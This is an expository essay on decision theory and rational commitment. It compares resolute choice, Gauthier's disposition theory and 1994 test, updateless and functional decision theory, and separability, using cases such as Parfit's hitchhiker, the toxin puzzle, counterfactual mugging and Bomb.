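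McClennen then applies the argument to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at once. They get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 1. He argues that rational players who know everything relevant about each other will not settle for 2. This goes further than his argument about the earlier game, where Player A keeps to a plan after B has done its part. Here each player must cooperate without seeing the other do so, and either would gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other did. McClennen answers that a player who reasons this way treats the other's choice as a given, like a natural event, which is separability in another form. His answer requires each player to know how the other reasons, and he grants that such assurance is often hard to get in real life.

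Resoluteness also leaves open which of several good plans to follow. Lotito studies a game in which A moves first, then B, then A again, and each can stop or go on. Stopping at the first step gives outcome *d*, at the second *c*, and at the third *b*. If nobody stops, the outcome is *a*. Suppose A ranks the outcomes *b*, *a*, *d*, *c* from best to worst, and B ranks them *a*, *d*, *c*, *b*. At the third step A would stop to get *b* rather than *a*. B would therefore stop at the second step to get *c*, so A stops at the first and they get *d*. Both prefer *a* to *d*, and they can reach *a* if A is resolute.

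If B's ranking is instead *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*, sophisticated players still end at *d*, but both would prefer either *a* or *b* to that outcome. They can reach *a* only if A holds back at the last step, and *b* only if B holds back at the middle one. Their willingness to keep to a plan does not settle whose restraint to rely on. Lotito suggests adding a theory of bargaining, and McClennen thinks cooperation among many agents needs one too.

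An agent that replaced its selfish goals with benevolent ones could still face a commitment problem that calls for restraint. Andreou borrows Peter Vanderschraaf's example of perfectly selfless shipwreck survivors with one biscuit between them. Each leaves it for the others, and all starve. They would better achieve their selfless goals if each ate a share against their own inclination. MacIntosh's narrower change, which attaches a new preference to the particular commitment, would not have this defect.

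### Gauthier's disposition theory

In a 1984 paper on deterrence and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier set out his earlier theory, on which acts are rational because they come from useful dispositions. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines how the book uses this idea to derive morality from self-interest. The argument is that an agent benefits from becoming a "constrained maximizer", who deals morally with others of the same kind, and so it is rational to treat them morally even when the agent would gain by cheating.

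The disposition theory solves all three cases. The hitchhiker pays, the toxin drinker drinks, and the deterrence agent retaliates after an attack if being ready to retaliate was worthwhile beforehand.

MacIntosh and Mark Vorobej both objected that a disposition to retaliate no longer benefits the agent once an attack has come. According to MacIntosh, Gauthier replied that when the agent adopted the disposition, it already allowed for the possibility that deterrence would fail, so weighing the harm of retaliation again would count it twice. But the calculation is different after an attack, because deterrence is no longer possible. Gauthier could insist that the useful disposition is one the agent never reconsiders, but after an attack the agent would also benefit from becoming willing to reconsider.

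Parfit (2001) describes someone who becomes disposed to ignore threats because that is the only way to stay free of a bully. In a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On the disposition theory, ignoring him is rational even if the person knows that both of them will die as a result. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

### The test of 1994

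In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier sets a stricter condition for sticking to a plan. When the time comes to carry it out, the agent must expect that doing so will leave it better off than if it had never committed itself. If the plan meets this condition, the agent should choose only among acts that it could have intended when it made the commitment. Otherwise, the agent should do whatever is then best.

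The plan need not have been the best one available. If you offer 100 dollars for something worth that much to you, and then realise that the owner would have taken 50, you should still pay the 100, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. If people reneged whenever they could have struck a better bargain, nobody would deal with them. But if you foolishly promise to meet someone at an hour you need to prepare for an important interview, you would have done better to promise nothing. In that case, you may break your word if the other person would suffer only a minor inconvenience.

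Gauthier thinks this test makes it rational to drink the toxin. He asks us to imagine spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube and a time lock set to pour the toxin into you in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of your intention, a million dollars would be worth the wretched night and the day's illness. Making up your mind to drink gets you the same money without the wretched night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". The comparison shows that being able to make up your mind to drink would be valuable, but someone who thinks drinking is irrational can accept this and still deny that a rational agent has that ability.

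| Commitment | Outcome had the agent made none | Outcome of carrying it out | Disposition theory | Test of 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker's promise | 0 | 90 | Pay | Pay |
| Toxin | Nothing | A million dollars and a day's illness | Drink | Drink |
| Threat that has failed | 40 | 0 | Retaliate | Hold back |

### Why threats fare worse than promises

An agent has to carry out a threat only if it has failed, unlike a promise, which falls due only after it has secured the other party's cooperation. In Gauthier's example, a farmer shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour who plans to stop helping, and the farmer threatens to let the lane fall into ruin if that happens. If the neighbour stops anyway and the farmer carries out the threat, the farmer has no usable lane, whereas without the threat he would have had a lane that he maintained alone. Gauthier came to think that an agent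 that carries out such a threat ignores what it has learned from the threat's failure. Since a rational agent cannot sincerely intend to do what it expects to be irrational, it cannot make the threat either.

Some promises fail the test for the same reason. Suppose a farmer who exchanges help with a neighbour has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0, while working alone gets him 5. The exchange has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, so promising to return the neighbour's help looks worthwhile. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so by the test he should break it. The only promise he can sincerely make is to return the help if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 if he returns the help, 0 if he does not, and 9 from working alone. His conditional promise is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her, so she refuses. Gauthier's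 test therefore rules out any single commitment that may leave the agent worse off than if it had made none, and ordinary threats are the main example.

Gauthier argues that carrying out a failed threat can still be rational as part of a policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one act of retaliation but still gain from the policy overall. Suppose the deterrence agent faced ten separate rivals and its threats stopped nine. Compared with making no threats, it would gain 60 nine times and lose 40 once, so it could carry out the failed threat and still be 500 ahead. But Gauthier excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would lose the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could gain. A threat of nuclear war is the obvious candidate. The policy argument also doesn't help an agent that faces one rival once, because it has no other successes to offset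 a failure.

### The gap and MacIntosh's criticism

An agent that follows Gauthier's 1994 test cannot sincerely threaten its one rival, however likely the threat is to work, so it has to settle for 40. It could make the threat if it changed its goals. If Gauthier is right, the hitchhiker and the toxin drinker can keep their goals, and only an agent with a risky threat to make would benefit from changing them. Gauthier accepts this limitation because he thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent does best as judged from every point in its life.

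MacIntosh does not accept Gauthier's later test. Gauthier judges a way of deliberating by whether using it makes the agent's life go best, and MacIntosh argues that the disposition theory does better by that standard. The later test protects the agent from an unlikely disaster but exposes it to a certain one, the attack it could have deterred. He also argues that the advantage an agent gives up by keeping a promise differs only in degree from the one it gives up by retaliating. This overlooks a difference that matters to Gauthier, which is that the hitchhiker who gives up 10 is still 90 better off than it would have been without the promise, while the agent who retaliates is 40 worse off than it would have been without the threat. Still, MacIntosh can fairly ask why that comparison should outweigh the expected value of making the threat, and he suspects that Gauthier has switched to avoiding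 the worst case without saying so.

MacIntosh thinks even promises fail the later test, because once the driver has done its part, the hitchhiker would gain by forming a new intention to keep the money. But Gauthier limits the hitchhiker to acts it could have intended while promising sincerely, which rules out keeping the money. Anyone who lifts this limit because the hitchhiker would now gain from lifting it is assuming the separability that Gauthier and McClennen reject.

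MacIntosh's most interesting charge is that Gauthier's later theory contradicts itself. Suppose the deterrence agent could have itself brainwashed into intending to retaliate. This would serve its aim, so on Gauthier's theory it should do it. But the theory also rules out the resulting intention, so MacIntosh argues that the agent should not do it either. The contradiction follows only if ruling out an intention also rules out causing oneself to have it. Parfit would deny this, since he thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier can hardly give the same reply, because he objected that Kavka's treatment of the toxin puzzle left a rational agent having to outwit its own rationality.

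## The case for choosing whole policies

Under Gauthier's test, an agent with a single risky threat to make must settle for 40 unless it changes its goals. Updateless decision theory (UDT) lets it make the threat without changing its goals, by following the policy that looked best before it learned anything about its situation.

### The rule

To value a policy π, the agent goes through each way *w* that the world might turn out, multiplies its utility by its probability given that the agent follows π, and adds up the results:

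V(π) = Σ P(*w* | π) × U(*w*)

The agent finds the policy with the highest V and performs the action that policy assigns to what the agent now observes. P is the agent's prior, the probabilities it held before making any observation. The observation only determines which of the policy's actions the agent performs, and worlds that the agent knows it is not in still count toward V. On the usual rule, the agent would first update P and drop every world that its observation rules out.

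Wei Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, chose one action at a time instead of a whole policy. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) illustrate the problem this causes with an agent that must press a red or a green button twice. The agent forgets its first choice before making the second, though it knows which try it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability *r*, red is worth 5*r* and green is worth 10(1 − *r*). It therefore presses red whenever *r* is above two-thirds, and can end up with $5 even though each choice was the best one given its beliefs. Dai's 2010 revision, UDT 1.1, uses the formula above to compare whole policies, so it presses green twice.

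Christopher Meacham arrived at nearly the same rule in a dispute with the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 to her. She gains by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and finishes with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have finished with almost 1. Arntzenius and his colleagues blame Eve's inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this amounts to saying she would do well in a different situation. She can do well in her actual one by following another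 rule, which is to do whatever she would have bound herself to do.

The 2009 paper calls this rule committal decision theory, and Meacham later renamed it *cohesive decision theory*. It values strategies by the agent's initial probabilities and initial utilities, so an agent that later acquired a taste for retaliation would still follow the strategy its first goals favoured. Meacham also gives a variant that uses current utilities, under which an agent could change its actions by changing its goals.

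Neither version requires the agent to have made a plan. Meacham says this is how his rule differs from the proposals of McClennen and Gauthier.

The rule also has a problem that McClennen's theory avoids. Consider an alcoholic who enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. McClennen allows agents who doubt they will follow through on their plans to be less resolute, but Meacham's formula scores a strategy as if the agent were certain to stick to it.

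### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from 2009, an agent can be disposed to follow a plan without having made one. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether you would have paid on heads, and gives you $100 if you would have and nothing otherwise. Suppose Omega explains the game only after the coin has landed heads.

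The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, and the policy of refusing is worth 0. A UDT agent therefore hands over the $10, even though it knows it will get nothing back. McClennen's agent can refuse, because it had never heard of the game and so has no plan to be resolute about. Gauthier's agent can refuse even if it promised in advance, since paying after heads leaves it $10 worse off than if it had promised nothing.

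Despite its name, an updateless agent can use evidence. Demski and colleagues change the case so that the coin has an unknown bias and you watch some practice tosses first. If, on tails, Omega considers what you would have done after seeing those same tosses, the best policy is to estimate the bias and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11, where the expected loss equals the expected gain. If Omega instead averages over what you would have done after every run of practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of what the tosses showed, because each refusal lowers your chance of the $100. Whether the agent uses the evidence depends on whether Omega's prediction takes it into account.

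### The hitchhiker and the deterrer

The hitchhiker pays as long as the driver catches more than one lie in ten. Even when it pays, it still values paying at 90 and keeping the money at 100.

If the deterrence agent's threat has a 99 per cent chance of working, a policy of retaliating is worth 99 and a policy of holding back is worth 40, so the agent launches if the threat fails. Gauthier's test forbids this, and so does McClennen's condition on a strict reading. UDT has no such condition and adds up the gains and losses across all the ways things might have gone. A 99 per cent chance of gaining 60 outweighs a 1 per cent chance of losing 40.

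MacIntosh's agent launches too, but only because it now prefers retaliating to holding back. If each agent could secretly disable its missiles, MacIntosh's agent would refuse, but the UDT agent would accept because its expected utility would rise from 99 to 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = 99.4.

A policy can also include MacIntosh's exception for undeterrable rivals without any new preference, because it can assign different actions to different observations.

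### When does a prediction depend on the decision?

These calculations assume that the driver's and the rival's expectations vary with the agent's policy. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, explains why they might. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best results, given that anything else computing the same function must produce the same output. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator both depend on the addition function, though neither affects the other.

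In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) objects that people can predict us without computing the same function we do. They may rely on our nationality or how we behaved last week. Parfit's driver relies on a blush. If blushing merely tends to accompany dishonesty, the functional theory seems to give the hitchhiker no reason to pay. MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical thing computes. A foreign calculator might display the same digits as ours but show a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It computes a different function if the sign means the same thing there as here, and the same function if the foreigners read the sign the opposite way.

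*Pragmatic FDT, and Predictors as Game Theory* (2026) proposes that the agent avoid the question by looking for a correspondence between its own choices and some process in the world, testing it as an engineer would, and acting on it only if that is profitable. Otherwise the agent does whatever will cause the best outcome. The hitchhiker then needs only good evidence that the driver's reading follows the hitchhiker's real willingness to pay. The UDT formula avoids the question more simply, by using the probability of each outcome given the policy. But the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that a theory relying on such probabilities will count correlations it should ignore. If a gene caused both smoking and ill health, a disposition to smoke would be evidence of the gene, and the agent would give up a harmless pleasure to avoid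 that evidence.

### Why a policy-chooser need not modify itself

An agent that can get 90 or 99 by following the right policy should gain nothing by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues prove a result of this kind for UDT 1.1.

An agent's actions can be divided into ordinary ones and self-modifying ones. A self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to certain later observations in certain ways, whatever responses its policy assigned to them. Each self-modifying action has an ordinary counterpart that looks the same from outside. For example, a robot might only pretend to take a soldering iron to its own circuits. To find the *effective policy* of any policy, we replace each self-modifying action with its counterpart and write the responses it would have forced into the policy. We repeat this until no self-modifying actions are left. An agent following the effective policy behaves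 exactly as the modified agent would have, without altering itself.

Suppose, for instance, that the hitchhiker can rewire itself in the desert so that it will have to pay.

| Policy | Effective policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rewire in the desert, keep the money at home | Pretend to rewire, pay at home | 90 |
| Pretend to rewire, pay at home | The same | 90 |
| Pretend to rewire, keep the money at home | The same | 0 |

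In the first row, the rewiring overrides the instruction to keep the money, so the hitchhiker pays.

*Policy fairness* assumes that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility, so V(π₁) = V(π₂) whenever eff(π₁) = eff(π₂). A world that fines agents for walking east can satisfy this assumption, but a world that fines them for being written in C++ cannot. The assumption allows rewards for what an agent would do elsewhere, which matters for an objection by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. In Newcomb's problem, you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box holding $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), describes a demon who fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's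 problem. People who would take one box in Newcomb's problem get $1,000 from the demon, and the others get $1,001,000.

Schwarz sees no reason to call the demon less fair than the original predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares could exclude the demon, because they claim superiority only where the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Policy fairness does not exclude it, and UDT 1.1 can handle it. A one-boxing policy gains $999,000 if the agent meets Newcomb's predictor and loses $1,000,000 if it meets the demon, so the agent should adopt the policy if its prior makes the predictor more likely than the demon by more than one part in a thousand. Schwarz is right that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing what the world is like, but a UDT agent can choose a policy using its prior over what the world might be like.

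The theorem is that, under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. Take any self-modifying policy *m* and let *e* be its effective policy. Since *e* contains no self-modification, there is nothing in it to replace, and *e* is its own effective policy. So *m* and *e* have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility:

V(*m*) = V(eff(*m*)) = V(*e*)

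But *e* is an ordinary policy that the agent could have chosen. So for every self-modifying policy, some ordinary policy is just as good, which proves the theorem.

### From edits of behaviour to changes of goal

In this proof, a self-modifying action is a list of forced responses, so to apply the theorem to a change of goals, we have to turn the new goal into such a list. Suppose a treatment would give the deterrence agent MacIntosh's revised scores. An agent with those scores would behave as before, except that it would retaliate against an attacker it could have deterred. We then model the treatment as an action that forces exactly those responses after each observation. If the new goal affects the outcome only through the acts it produces, the agent can get the same 99 by performing those acts without changing its goals.

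That condition can fail if other agents respond to what the agent wants as well as to what it would do. It can also fail if the agent's original goal makes the new one valuable in itself. For example, someone who cares about enjoying meals and has committed to a year of bland food does better by acquiring a taste for it than by eating the same meals with distaste.

The theorem also has two limits. First, an agent that never strictly prefers to modify itself may still be indifferent, as the hitchhiker is between the first two rows of the table, and it could break the tie by modifying itself. It will refuse a new goal that would make it behave worse by its present standards, but the theorem gives it no reason to refuse one that would leave its behaviour unchanged. Second, the theorem applies only to agents that already follow UDT 1.1. An agent that chooses afresh at each step can gain from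 modifying itself, although it could change how it chooses without changing its goals.

Demski and colleagues are themselves dissatisfied with the proof, because UDT 1.1 settles every choice in one calculation. The agent that might modify itself already knows everything its later self will do, so the question of trusting that later self hardly arises. Because a real agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation, Demski and colleagues return to UDT 1.0, which considers one action at a time while uncertain about the others.

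The first result for UDT 1.0 adds an assumption of *policy coordination*, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each act it prescribes must look at least as good as the agent's own act in that situation. Suppose the agent strictly prefers some self-modifying action. By policy fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. By policy coordination, the ordinary action in the effective policy must then look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference. The proof works only because it assumes that the agent never gets stuck on the red button, so it doesn't explain how the agent could come to trust itself.

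The second result comes closer. The agent does not know what it will do later, but it knows that it will use the UDT 1.0 rule. It expects that rule to find the best later act, so it gains nothing by forcing a particular one. This result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it. Each self-modification can also change the agent's response to only one observation. MacIntosh's smallest revision might just fit within that limit if an attack could come in only one way, but most new goals would change an agent's conduct in many situations, so the result does not cover them.

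Another difficulty is that an agent with limited computing power starts with a nearly arbitrary prior, because it has not had time to think. It is hard to see why it should be bound by what it would have wanted then. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as though it had updated wherever that is advantageous, as you do when Omega takes the practice tosses into account, but they have not yet found a way to guarantee this.

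### Bomb

MacAskill thinks a case he calls Bomb shows that no theory of this family can be right. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note telling you so. If she had predicted that you would take Left, she would have put nothing in it. She made only one error in every trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what you chose.

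As MacAskill tells it, the case is ambiguous. If the predictor worked out what you would do on seeing an *empty* Left box, she should have predicted Left. In that case she put the bomb there by mistake, and even a UDT agent takes Right. For the objection to work, she must have predicted your response to seeing the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing *D* dollars. A policy of taking Right costs $100, while taking Left costs, on average, *D* dollars divided by a trillion trillion. Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion, so below that figure you should take Left even when you see the bomb and know you will burn to death.

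MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. The principle also rules out paying in the hitchhiker case, because a hitchhiker who has arrived home knows that paying brings 90 and keeping the money brings 100. MacAskill accepts this and suggests using causal decision theory, which judges a thing by what it causes, to assess characters as well as acts. On this view, the hitchhiker should be the sort of agent that pays, but its act of paying is still wrong. Parfit took a similar view of the man who swallowed the drug.

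Bentham's Bulldog makes the same objection with a predictor who puts everyone into a deep sleep and wakes you only if it foresees that you will cut off your own leg thirty years later. The blogger argues that once you are awake, it would be crazy to do it. But this case has the same structure as the hitchhiker case, except that you lose a leg instead of paying a fare. Someone who would pay the driver but refuse to cut off the leg needs a reason other than Guaranteed Payoffs to treat the cases differently, and neither the thirty-year delay nor the gore seems to be one.

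The hitchhiker has had a lift and the sleeper has been woken, but the person who burns in Bomb has gained nothing, because the predictor made a mistake. Bomb resembles the failed threat in this respect. Gauthier's 1994 test allows for this difference, since it has the hitchhiker pay but lets the person facing the bomb take Right. So one can reject UDT's verdict on Bomb without going back to choosing afresh at every step, but only by giving up the risky threat as well.

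Abram Demski, replying to MacAskill, defends taking Left. By the odds given in the case, an agent disposed to take Left will almost certainly find an empty box and save $100. Demski compares someone who complains on seeing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. MacAskill had objected that judging by the prior is absurd in ordinary life, since someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that they prefer hummus should obviously eat hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the prior is to eat whichever one you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich objection but doesn't settle the bomb case, because a person who sees the bomb can still avoid it, whereas a gambler who has lost cannot get the stake back.

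*Pragmatic FDT* compares Bomb to ransomware. A criminal who can foresee which companies will pay will attack only those. A company that never pays therefore loses its data only on the rare occasion when the criminal misjudges it. Most people can see the sense in refusing to pay even then. The comparison makes the verdict on Bomb less bizarre, but a real company usually has a further reason to refuse, which is to deter other criminals. MacAskill put his chooser alone at the end of the universe to remove every reason of that kind.

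A reader of MacAskill's essay gave a different reply. If the predictor simulated you looking at a bomb, you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation. Someone who cares only about *this* self would take Right, reasoning that the choice makes no difference to a simulation that is about to end but a terrible difference to a person. UDT cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another reader suggested that a selfish person could commit to UDT with an adjusted utility function, but the first replied that such a person would no longer be selfish in the original way. If that is correct, some agents would have to change their goals to become updateless, although the first reader thought that nobody needs to build an AI with such goals.

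### A theory of commitment instead?

Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"*, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. (LessWrong is the online forum where Dai and others developed UDT.) On his view, decision theorists can still say that it is irrational to take Left. But everyone agrees that it is often good to bind oneself in advance, so everyone should make what he calls the "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it will pay the driver while thinking it irrational, and will take the box with the bomb. Schmied believes people can do this, much as they can get out of bed because they told themselves to the night before, though he grants that whether anyone could keep the commitment when facing a bomb is an empirical question.

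The proposal makes the theory easier to accept, but also makes it a kind of precommitment that needs no contract. It takes effect only once the agent commits, so committing today cannot influence a prediction that someone made yesterday by studying what the agent was like then, whereas UDT applies whenever the prediction was made. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for humans, since nobody has yet predicted them closely enough. He also describes the commitment as a new sense of acting correctly, a loyalty to one's past self so deep that the person facing the bomb would hate himself for breaking it. A hitchhiker who pays because he would otherwise hate himself is much like MacIntosh's hitchhiker, who pays because he has come to dislike cheating.

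Schwarz doubts that someone who has bound himself decides anything when the time comes. Such a person carries out the plan blindly, like an automaton, so a rational agent might end up taking one box in Newcomb's problem without ever having rationally chosen to. Dai objected to Schmied's proposal because he did not want to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational while there was still hope of an account on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied replied that he did not think the framing ultimately worked either, and that he had offered it to get the two camps to talk.

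## The case against acting on the plan

Resolute agents and updateless agents both pay a driver who has already brought them home. Defenders of sophisticated choice think this is a mistake. Once the hitchhiker is home, its choice affects only whether it ends up with 90 or 100, and 100 is better by its own goal.

A sophisticated agent can take the past into account. If it would lose future lifts by breaking a promise, it considers that loss. But it treats having adopted a plan like any other fact about the past, which matters only if it changes the results of acting now.

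### Reasons that expire

Johan Gustafsson states this view precisely in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). Under his principle of Decision-Tree Separability, whether an option is rational at some point does not depend on parts of the decision problem that the agent can no longer reach. This is the separability that McClennen rejects. Gustafsson needs it to show that agents with disorderly preferences will pay for things they could have kept for free, because a resolute agent could avoid paying by planning to refuse every trade. He finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all.

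In the simplest version, the agent follows its plan even though it would prefer not to. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences among outcomes should already include everything it cares about, so if it still prefers to abandon the plan, it has no further reason to follow it. A defender of resolute choice can point out that paying leaves the hitchhiker with 90, whereas without the plan it would have had 0. Gustafsson answers that this comparison was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies once the hitchhiker is home, because the alternative to paying is then keeping the money, not a night in the desert.

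In another version, the agent cares about keeping to its plans, so it treats paying as planned and merely paying as different outcomes. Gustafsson asks why it should care, since its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply and a past decision is not in itself a reason. He adds that, leaving the plan aside, the agent wanted to deviate even when it made the plan. This is true of the hitchhiker, so it cannot defend paying as loyalty to an earlier, better judgement.

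### Is separability argued for or assumed?

Gustafsson assumes separability through most of his book and defends it near the end, in what he describes in an online discussion as a separate step in his argument. But the defence's central premise is that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice, and McClennen denies something very close to that. The point about expired reasons is stronger, because the resolute agent then has to say what the plan still contributes.

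The economist Peter Hammond used separability in 1988 to argue for expected utility theory, under which agents should weight the value of each outcome by its probability. Johanna Thoma reconstructs his argument in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), using a lottery with 100 tickets. An agent prefers $1 million for certain to a gamble that pays $1 million on 89 tickets, $5 million on ten and nothing on the last. She also prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Many people share these preferences, which together violate expected utility theory.

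Suppose she chooses only after learning that one of the last eleven tickets has been drawn. In both cases she faces the same options, a certain $1 million or a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. If she judges them afresh, she will choose the same way both times and so go against one of her original preferences. Hammond required agents to choose afresh at each step and also to reach the outcome they would have chosen if they had decided everything at the start. Given some technical assumptions, only an agent that maximises expected utility can always do both.

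This proof assumes separability rather than supporting it. Thoma argues that Hammond's two requirements rest on different ideas of what the agent's ends are. If the agent's ends depend on her preferences among the prospects still open to her, choosing afresh serves them, and she has no reason to match her original choice. If they depend on her preferences among the prospects open at the start, risks that have already passed still count, and choosing afresh can be a mistake. Thoma finds the second idea implausible, but the economist Mark Machina seems to hold it, since he regards a risk that someone has borne as consumed rather than irrelevant.

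Making the hitchhiker's preferences orderly would not help, because they already fit expected utility theory. It would get 90 if it could fix all its choices in the desert, since it would then promise and pay, but it gets 0 because it chooses afresh later. Hammond's requirements conflict here because the driver, unlike a lottery draw, responds to what the hitchhiker is going to do.

Some agents may choose wrongly if they follow separability. Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* describes someone who wants to minimise her maximum possible regret. She doesn't know how likely three events are, and she measures regret by how much better she would have done with another option in the same event.

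| Gamble | Pays in event 1 | Pays in event 2 | Pays in event 3 | Greatest regret with all three available | Greatest regret once B has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

She gives up B, intending to take A. If she then considers only what is left, C looks better than A. Verbeek thinks she should still take A, because someone who cares about regret can regret having given up B. Gustafsson would reply that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost and that caring about it is irrational. He acknowledges that this goes beyond purely formal decision theory, which doesn't limit what agents may care about in this way. So his defence of separability depends partly on a view about which goals are rational. The hitchhiker doesn't have the goal of avoiding regret, and separability is much harder to resist in that case.

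Rejecting separability does not commit anyone to drinking the toxin. Wlodek Rabinowicz rejects a version of it in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995) and proposes "wise choice", which combines foresight with the possibility of adjusting one's preferences to a plan. His later theory of "unified choice" tells an agent to act at each moment on its current evaluation of the whole decision problem, including the parts already past. But Fumagalli argues in *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (2021) that both theories imply nobody can rationally intend to drink the toxin. This makes sense, because someone who looks back over the whole problem with a million dollars in the bank still prefers to have the money without the illness.

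A resolute agent therefore needs a reason to let its earlier evaluation govern what it does now. In a discussion of Andreou's recent work, Thoma notes that judging a series of choices as a whole conflicts with "time slice rationality". This view, common among decision theorists, holds that rationality makes demands on an agent only at a single time. If ways of choosing should be judged by their success, McClennen's pragmatic argument gives a reason to reject it.

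### Doing well and choosing rationally

Parfit's "rational irrationality" shows why many philosophers doubt this test. Drugging himself was the best thing the man could do to foil the robber, but its success doesn't make his ravings rational. Likewise, a hitchhiker's success in getting a ride may not make it rational to pay afterward.

Parfit also distinguishes a theory that requires people to act in ways that frustrate the aims it gives them from one he calls "self-effacing", which requires them to make themselves believe a different theory. A defender of sophisticated choice can accept that it is self-effacing in the desert. On this view, the hitchhiker should come to believe in resolute choice if possible, even though the belief would be false.

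The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper make a similar point about Newcomb's problem, in which people who take one box usually end up richer. They argue that if someone accurately predicts irrational behaviour and rewards it, irrational people will do well. Meacham replies that this shows only that a defender of taking both boxes can be consistent. Those who favour taking one box deny that it is irrational.

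Meacham also describes a case in which nobody rewards irrationality. A man in the desert is an hour's walk from both Aleppo and Damascus. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside. Death has predicted which city he will go to and is waiting there. Each step towards Aleppo gives the man evidence that Death is in Aleppo, so he turns back, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. Meacham argues that if the man judges each step by what it will cause, he will spend four hours walking back and forth, thirsty and tired, and then make for the nearer city. He can foresee all this and would gladly bind himself to one direction. Meacham accepts that we cannot blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. But other theories avoid this result without binding, so he counts it against the standard view.

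David Velleman has a more basic objection to using success as the test. As Verbeek reports it, Velleman thinks that asking which way of choosing is rational is like asking whether a belief is true, not like making a practical choice for the best results. To choose a procedure because it succeeds, we must already be using a procedure that favours success, so the argument is circular. Verbeek thinks this circularity troubles only people who share Velleman's view of the question, since a pragmatist denies that accepting a procedure means believing something true. But he agrees that the toxin case makes the pragmatist's position look odd. Resolute people do better in that case because the billionaire rewards resoluteness, whatever the merits of the act they resolve to do.

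Gauthier rejects the comparison between action and belief. Someone living under Stalin might see that his life would go better if he believed everything the party said, even though the evidence was against it. But Gauthier thinks nobody can recognise, while acting, that an act will make their life go better and still think that procedures aimed at success forbid it. Verbeek replies that Gauthier should have compared the success of an act with the truth of a belief, not with its benefits. Nobody can recognise that a belief is true and still think that procedures aimed at truth forbid it. The comparison therefore holds, and a rational procedure can sometimes fail, just as a rational belief can be false.

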